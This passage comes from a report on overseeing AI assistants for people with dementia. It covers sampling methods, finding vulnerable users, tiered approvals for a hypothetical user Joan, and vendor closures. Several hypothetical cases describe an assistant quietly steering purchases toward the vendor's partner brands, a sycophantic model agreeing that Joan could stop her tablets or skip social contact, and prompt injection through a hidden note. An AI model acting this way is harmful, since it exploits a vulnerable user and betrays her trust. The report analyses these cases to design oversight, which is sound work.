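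Inspectors can also study rare faults by testing the model itself. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which draws replies from a second model that produces harmful ones more often. It then weights each reply by the real model's probability of giving it, divided by the second model's probability. For example, if a harmful reply has a 1 in 10,000 chance from the real model and a 1 in 10 chance from the second, it counts as a thousandth of a reply. A hundred samples would include about ten harmful replies, which together count as a hundredth of a reply. Dividing that by the hundred samples gives an estimated rate of 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 30,000 replies for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one harmful reply. But inspectors need to know how likely the real model was to produce each reply, and for many commercial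 models only the vendor can tell them. The method also estimates the risk for a single message and cannot show how often users send it.

### Who is vulnerable

Sampling only from vulnerable users reduces the work by a factor of 50, but it requires knowing who they are. A list of people whose memory is failing would be valuable to fraudsters and advertisers. Data protection law in the EU and the UK treats health information as especially sensitive and lets companies use it only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent. There are at least three ways to find these users, and each misses some of them.

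**Opt-in registration.** Users, or their proxies, could volunteer to have their logs sampled. British energy suppliers already keep voluntary registers of customers who need extra help because of age, illness or disability. Even low uptake should provide enough people. If 2 per cent of 10 million users are vulnerable and only 1 per cent of those register, there will be 2,000 people to sample from. But those who register are more likely to have a relative looking out for them, so the sample will miss people with nobody to help them. The vendor should not know who has registered, or it could treat them better than everyone else.

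A vendor could use software to look for signs of confusion in users' conversations. Sharma and colleagues have shown that a vendor can search for vulnerability in this way at scale. A quick first check kept almost 90 per cent of the relevant conversations, and a stronger model then rated those that passed. But the researchers were looking mainly for distress and crisis, and their software assessed each conversation separately. It could miss a user who asks the same sensible question three days in a row, because each conversation might look normal on its own.

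Even a mediocre classifier would save a lot of work. Suppose it recognises 80 per cent of vulnerable users and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. About a quarter of the people it flags would be vulnerable, and a random sample would need about 1,200 logs from flagged users instead of 15,000 from all users. But among 10 million users, the classifier would wrongly label 490,000 as possibly impaired. The vendor should therefore use the labels only to draw the sample and then delete them, and an outsider should check that it has done so.

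**Care organisations.** Memory clinics, home-care agencies and charities already know many people with dementia, and could ask them or their proxies for permission to collect their assistant logs. If one client in ten uses an assistant and one in three of those agrees, the organisations would have to approach 9,000 people to get logs from 300. Recruiting this way would miss people who have no diagnosis and receive no care, such as Wongbandue, who was still waiting for his screening.

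When the inspectors request the 300 logs, the vendor could work out that these users probably have dementia. The inspectors could hide which logs they want by requesting another 2,700 at random and deleting those unread, but this would transfer many other people's conversations without benefiting them.

Care organisations seem the best main source because they know their clients and can explain what they are asking for. Inspectors could add a smaller sample, selected with the vendor's classifier, to reach people without a diagnosis. If the rate of a fault differs greatly between the two samples, one of them is probably missing an important group.

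### The methods compared

The costs below are for one year and are based on the assumptions above. Inspection has two rows because visiting a home and examining a shared model cost very different amounts.

| Method | Cost of one more user | Faults found | Faults missed | Scarce resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection by home visit | About nine hours of an inspector's time | Unwanted goods, wrong family settings, a user who looks frightened | Most of what happens between visits | Inspectors |
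| Inspection of the shared model | Almost nothing, apart from complaints | Faults that recur for many users, including some kinds of targeting | Faults from memory, connected tools, permissions and family settings | Realistic test users and access to the model |
| Logs, read by sample | Storage, and almost no reading | Faults in real use, with an estimate of how common they are | Very rare faults, missing entries and most individual cases | Knowledge of who is vulnerable |
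| Remote monitoring, with human review of alerts | About six hours of a reviewer's time | Individual cases, sometimes in time to stop them | Harms nobody foresaw and real alerts that the reviewer dismisses | Attention, and the user's privacy |

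## Approvals, escalation and redress in one household

Oversight that works for 10 million users also has to work in a single household. In one invented case, Joan is 81, has moderate dementia and lives alone in Sheffield. Her daughter Helen lives in Bristol, rings most evenings and visits once a month. Such distances are common in families that use this kind of technology. Amazon once ran a service for older people and their relatives called Alexa Together, and 65 per cent of its customers kept in touch across different cities, according to Amazon's *Alexa Together is helping bridge the miles between families*.

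Joan's assistant talks through a kitchen speaker. It gives reminders, sends messages, orders shopping and books appointments. Her family doctor, Dr Shah, sees her every few months. While she still could, Joan gave Helen lasting powers of attorney over her money and welfare, and asked Pat, an old friend who lives two streets away, to keep an eye on Helen. An assessment found that Joan can decide about reminders, familiar groceries and messages to people she knows, but usually can't weigh the risk of paying a stranger or starting a subscription.

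### A model proposes and fixed rules decide

*Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (Medda and Gong, 2026) describes a software design that would suit this household. A language model looks at what has happened and proposes a next step. Ordinary software with fixed rules then permits the step, refuses it or refers it to a person. The task stays open until there is evidence of the outcome, somebody else accepts responsibility for it, or the system records a permitted reason to stop. The model cannot change the rules, the list of contacts or the care plan, so a fraudster who persuades it to propose a step still has to get past the rules.

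The design gives software five levels of authority:

- **A0:** observe and record, such as noting a routine event at home.
- **A1:** propose or explain, such as suggesting that someone look into a change in sleep.
- **A2:** carry out a reversible step that the care plan already allows, such as a reminder the person has agreed to.
- **A3:** share a summary or start a professional review, which needs a named person's approval.
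- **A4:** diagnose, change medication, restrain someone or deny them a service. The software has no tool for doing any of these.

An A3 approval lists who gave it, in what role, for what purpose, when it expires, and which version of the care records the approver relied on. If Joan says on Tuesday that Helen should stop getting news about her health, the records get a new version number, so a summary approved for Helen on Monday can no longer go out.

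The rules work like a multiplication. Let *C* be 1 if the person's consent covers the action and 0 if it does not. *R* does the same for the roles of the people involved, *P* for the required approval and *Q* for the quality of the data. The action can go ahead only if

*C* × *R* × *P* × *Q* = 1

and its estimated risk is within a range set for that kind of action. Only then does the planner rank the remaining options, by their benefit minus penalties for possible harm, extra work and uncertainty. An alert that would save Helen an hour therefore cannot go out if Joan has not consented to it, because one zero makes the whole product zero.

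### A dose with no record

Medda and Gong's worked example is a medication dispenser that has no record of a scheduled dose. For Joan, the software would store "no opening recorded at eight" rather than "dose missed", because she may have taken tablets from another packet, the message may be late, or the dispenser may have broken. The software then checks whether she is away and whether the device has failed before. If neither explains the gap, the model might propose a second reminder, which is an A2 step that the rules allow. Asking a professional to review the matter is an A3 step and needs approval first.

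Suppose Joan says she has taken the tablets. The software records this as her report, not as confirmation, and alerts Helen, who replies that she will ring. Helen has now accepted the task but not finished it, so it stays open under her name with a deadline. A pharmacist or Dr Shah should decide whether Joan takes a late dose.

Medda and Gong tested the design on 18 scenarios, including a delayed test result, a duplicate alert, a relative who no longer has permission to receive messages, and a note containing a hidden instruction. The full design passed all 18 and attempted no forbidden actions. A simpler design that responds to each event with a preset action passed 2 and attempted 5 forbidden actions. Another, which acts on a model's proposal without lasting memory or fixed rules, passed 1 and attempted 6.

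The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because Medda and Gong derived the scenarios from the same requirements as the design, and many scenarios demanded records that the simpler designs do not keep. They also fixed the proposed actions in advance, so no language model had to interpret anything, and the tools were mock-ups. The results of removing single parts are more informative, because the removals caused specific failures. Without the fixed rules, the design passed 13 scenarios and attempted five forbidden actions. Without its memory of unfinished tasks, it passed 12 and lost track of all six tasks it should have kept open.

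The test used no patient data and provides no evidence about health, carers' workload or cost. There is some reason to doubt a health benefit. Medda and Gong cite a review that found, with high certainty, that case management does not keep people with dementia out of hospital, and better coordination by software may not either.

### Who approves what

The arrangement below applies the five levels to Joan's assistant. Medda and Gong do not cover shopping, so the purchase levels and the amounts are proposals.

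| Action | Who approves | What the log holds | Who gets an alert | Who reviews it later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder about a meal or programme (A2) | Joan | Time and her reply | Nobody | Helen, a few each month |
| Reminder to take tablets (A2) | Joan, in advance; times follow the prescription | Reminder, reply and the dispenser's own record | Helen after an hour, then Pat, then a care service | Dr Shah, at medication reviews |
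| Message to a known contact (A2) | Joan, after hearing it read back | Recipient, time and encrypted text | Nobody | Nobody, unless someone complains |
| Message to a new contact (A3) | Joan, then Helen, who sees the name but not the text | The same, with both approvals | Pat, the same day | Pat, monthly |
| Usual groceries up to £60 a week (A2) | Joan | Products compared, order and receipt | Nobody | Helen and Pat, monthly |
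| Other goods up to £50 (A2) | Joan, after hearing what similar things she owns | The same | Helen, the same day | Helen and Pat, monthly |
| Larger purchase, subscription or new payee (A3) | Joan and Helen | The same, with both approvals | Pat, the same day | Pat, using the bank's list of payments |
| Booking a medical appointment (A2) | Joan | Request and the surgery's confirmation | Helen, if Joan agrees | The surgery, if Joan does not turn up |
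| Cancelling a medical appointment (A3) | Joan, or Helen if Joan cannot say what it is for | Reason and confirmation | Helen | Dr Shah |
| Changing a dose (A4) | Nobody; the assistant cannot do it | The request | The surgery, the next working day | Dr Shah |
| Changing limits, contacts or alerts (A3) | Joan, or Helen if Joan cannot decide | Old and new settings, and who changed them | Pat, at once | Pat, monthly |

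Helen has a say only over actions whose consequences Joan usually cannot weigh, because a say over anything else would give her a veto over a capable adult. If Joan can weigh a particular larger purchase on the day, her own approval should be enough. Joan's solicitor is on the list of known contacts from the start, so Joan can write to the solicitor without Helen finding out.

Some approvals depend on the assistant having understood the request. Yadav and colleagues built AI-Care to ask a question when a request is unclear, and to read out a numbered list when several records match. If Joan knows two Margarets, she should hear both surnames before the assistant sends a message to either.

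If Helen doesn't accept the alert about tablets within, say, half an hour, it goes to Pat, and after another half hour to a paid care service. Medda and Gong include a scenario with no family carer because many systems wrongly assume that a relative is always available. Dr Shah's surgery is not in the chain, since no surgery will monitor an inbox all morning for one patient's tablets.

### Purchases that slowly favour the vendor's partners

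Suppose the vendor makes deals with a few brands, and the assistant starts to choose them a little more often. Every order still meets the rules, because each is under the limit and Joan says yes. If her £45 weekly shop becomes 8 per cent dearer, she loses £187 a year. But the weekly difference is only £3.60, which is less than her bill rises when she has run out of washing powder. Helen sees the list every month but does not know which brands have deals with the vendor.

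Counting the partners' products in one household would not show whether the assistant favours them. If Joan buys 40 items a month and a fifth of them normally come from those brands, she would expect eight. Assuming each choice is independent, chance alone would produce 12 or more in about one month in eleven. Across 10,000 such households, a rise from 20 to 30 per cent would be unmistakable.

An inspector who samples many users' logs would therefore probably notice first, perhaps after several months. Helen might notice sooner if she checked the prices of five items at another shop every three months. If a partner's product costs the same as Joan's usual one and is slightly worse, perhaps only Joan will notice, and she may remark that the tea tastes funny without finding out why.

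### A relative who misuses access

Suppose Helen gets into debt. She raises the spending limit to £500, tells her mother, Joan, that the cleaner needs paying, and adds her own second account as the cleaner's. The rules permit all this because the checks confirm Helen's identity but not her honesty. Pat gets an alert the same day about the new limit and payee, and knows that Joan has no cleaner. Pat can ask the bank to investigate and can report Helen to the Public Guardian, who can investigate attorneys.

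This works only if Helen cannot switch off Pat's alerts. If anyone tries to remove Pat, the change should take effect only after two weeks, and Pat and one other person should be told during that time.

Helen could steal without changing the settings. If she added £15 of things for herself to the £45 shop before each monthly visit, she would stay within the £60 limit and take £180 a year without triggering an alert. Pat might eventually wonder about dog food in a house with no dog, but nobody would notice if Helen chose things her mother might buy, or if she and Pat were colluding. The log also would not show what Helen told Joan on the phone before Joan said yes.

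### An update that changes the model for everyone

Medda and Gong's design includes a circuit breaker. When the model, the rules, the memory format or a tool changes, it suspends automation until the relevant tests pass again. If an update made the assistant order everything twice, suitable tests could catch the fault before the assistant ordered anything for Joan. Reminders at fixed times should run on simple software that doesn't use the model, so that updates don't interrupt them.

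The circuit breaker would probably miss a change in how the assistant talks. If Joan says she feels well and could stop her tablets, a more agreeable model might tell her that sounds sensible. The rules would not block this reply because it doesn't use a tool. If Joan acts on the advice, the dispenser will show a missed dose the next morning and Helen will hear about it by nine. But if the model agrees that Helen interferes too much, or that it is too cold to go to the lunch club, no sensor will detect it, and a relative may put the change in Joan down to her dementia.

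Complaints from other users may help Joan before anyone in her household notices a problem. OpenAI began to limit the damage from an update that made its model flatter users two days after finishing the release. But such complaints help Joan only if the model treats her like everybody else. Helen could keep 20 of Joan's typical remarks, with private details removed, and try them on each new version. Reading the replies would take about ten minutes. A dementia charity could do the same for thousands of households if vendors announced updates and kept the old version available for a few weeks.

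### A vendor that closes the service

In December 2024, Embodied announced the end of Moxie, its companion robot for children aged 5 to 10. All of Moxie's abilities needed a constant connection to an AI system in the cloud, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). Embodied told families in its *Closing FAQs* that an investor had withdrawn at the last minute and that the robot would probably stop working within days, though it could not give a date. There would be no support staff or refunds, and parents would also lose their app. Embodied pointed out that its terms of service did not require notice. *I don't Want You to Die* (2025), a study of who bears responsibility for the children's distress, mentions videos of children sobbing and pleading for someone to save their friend.

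Ollie, an assistant much closer to Joan's, coordinated families' schedules, meals and payments by text message until it closed on 6 November. Ramesh (2026) had reported its seed funding on 8 September, in *San Diego AI startup Ollie secures $7.5 million in seed funding*. The company promised instructions for exporting data and refunds for unused months, according to Chen (2026) in *AI Assistant Shutdown Closes Ollie's $7.5M Family App*. Mem, a note-taking assistant, is giving its users 60 days, from 16 November to 15 January, and help with moving their notes, according to Moody (2026) in *Mem is shutting down*. Sixty days would be enough for Joan's family to find a replacement, unlike the few days Moxie's users had.

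Helen should notice a closure on the first morning, but only if she treats silence as a warning. If the reminders and her alerts come from the same company, both will stop, and she will get no alerts, just as in a good week. The dispenser, which comes from a different company, should therefore send her a short message every morning, and she should ring if it hasn't arrived by half past nine. Any notice of closure should go to Helen and Pat as well as Joan. A sheet of paper on the fridge can list who or what takes over each job, such as the dispenser's own alarm and a standing order for groceries. Helen should also save a copy of the log every month, since there may be nobody to ask for one after a closure.

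A change of owner could be harder to notice than a closure. Character.AI, a chatbot company, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?*. Hong (2026) reported that the company planned to sell the private conversations of more than 21 million American accounts and its internal risk scores for users it had flagged (*Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The agreement proposed in November did not limit how the buyer could use or pass on this information, and 42 attorneys general objected.

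On 2 December the company announced a winning bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration and said that the platform would keep running (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). A court hearing was still to come, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). If Joan's vendor were sold like this, she would hear the same voice the next morning, but a buyer she had never heard of might own a score for how confused she is. Nobody in the household would know unless the vendor had to tell them.

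### What to do after a finding

Suppose Helen's price check in March shows that four of the five items cost more than her mother's old brands. She can move shopping from A2 to A1, so that the assistant can suggest a list but Helen has to place the order. The assistant still handles reminders, messages and appointments. The change is easy if the permissions are in the fixed rules, because nobody has to retrain the model or get it to follow a new instruction. But a model that misleads Joan about soap may mislead her about other things, so Helen should also compare a week of pill reminders with the dispenser's record.

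Helen should secure the evidence before anyone resets the assistant. The same day, she can save her own copy of the log and ask the vendor in writing to keep its records, including the model version and the hidden instructions. The vendor should stop any scheduled deletion of the conversations involved. She also needs receipts from the shop, since the vendor's log may be wrong.

Helen should tell Joan about it herself, in the morning, when Joan is at her best. Medda and Gong think an explanation should tell the person what the system noticed, what it is about to do, whom it will tell, and how to object or correct a mistake. Helen might say, "The kitchen helper has been buying expensive soap. I'll do the order for now. It will still remind you about your tablets. Is that all right?" A note by the speaker could repeat this. When Joan asks the assistant why it won't order, it should give the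 same answer in short pieces. Yadav and colleagues found that their speech software read long replies too fast for older users to follow easily. If Joan understands and would rather keep ordering for herself, she can, because the £3.60 a week is her own money.

No single British regulator covers everything the assistant does. Helen can report problems with the shopping to Citizens Advice, which passes consumer complaints to Trading Standards. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. The Information Commissioner handles misuse of Joan's data, and the medicines regulator handles faulty medical devices. A daughter with a full-time job should not have to work out where to complain, so it would be better if the vendor had to forward serious complaints to the right regulator within a few days and search other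 users' logs for the same fault.

Joan's £187 loss is too small to justify hiring a lawyer, but if 100,000 users lost as much, the total would be £18.7 million. The vendor should calculate each user's loss from the logs and refund it without waiting for a claim, because users with dementia are among the least likely to make one. Compensation for an injury would be harder to get, because if Joan went into hospital after missing her tablets, she would probably have to show that the assistant's fault caused the admission.

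A bankrupt vendor may have nothing to pay with. Embodied said only that it would try to prioritize refunds for purchases from the last 30 days, and only if it found a buyer. Vendors that serve people like Joan could be required to post a security bond, as court-appointed deputies usually are. The bond could pay for refunds and a few months of basic reminders.

### When to remove the assistant

Some users depend on an assistant for their health, so unplugging it, as Helen may be tempted to do, could harm them. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* describes Dena Divelbiss, 63, who remembers her ten medications with the help of ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot. Others depend on it for company. ElliQ greets Anthony Niemiec every morning and asks how he slept, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Forget Gen Z*.

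Losing a companion like this can hurt. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online communities of people with AI companions, found intense grief among those who saw the companion as most human. People who thought the change was reversible got stuck trying to fix it, while those who had chosen to end the relationship felt more closure. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) points out that no illness or gradual reduction in contact precedes such a loss, and that there is no hope of reunion afterwards.

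Regulators can cause this harm too. In July 2026 China banned AI services that lead to emotional dependence, and some users have since described an "emotional void", according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026).

People who post about their companions online are probably more attached than most, and their accounts are little help in predicting how someone with dementia would react. Joan might forget the assistant within a week, or she might ask every morning where it has gone and be upset each time by the answer.

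Removing the whole assistant over £3.60 a week would be a mistake, since missed tablets could do Joan far more harm. If it had encouraged her to stop taking them, or invited her to meet it in another city, Helen would have to remove it, however fond of it Joan was. When the danger is less urgent, Helen can replace it one job at a time over a few weeks, keep the reminders at the same hours and let Joan help choose the new voice. When it is urgent, Helen should switch off the conversation that day, leave the plain tablet alarm running and ask Pat to go round.
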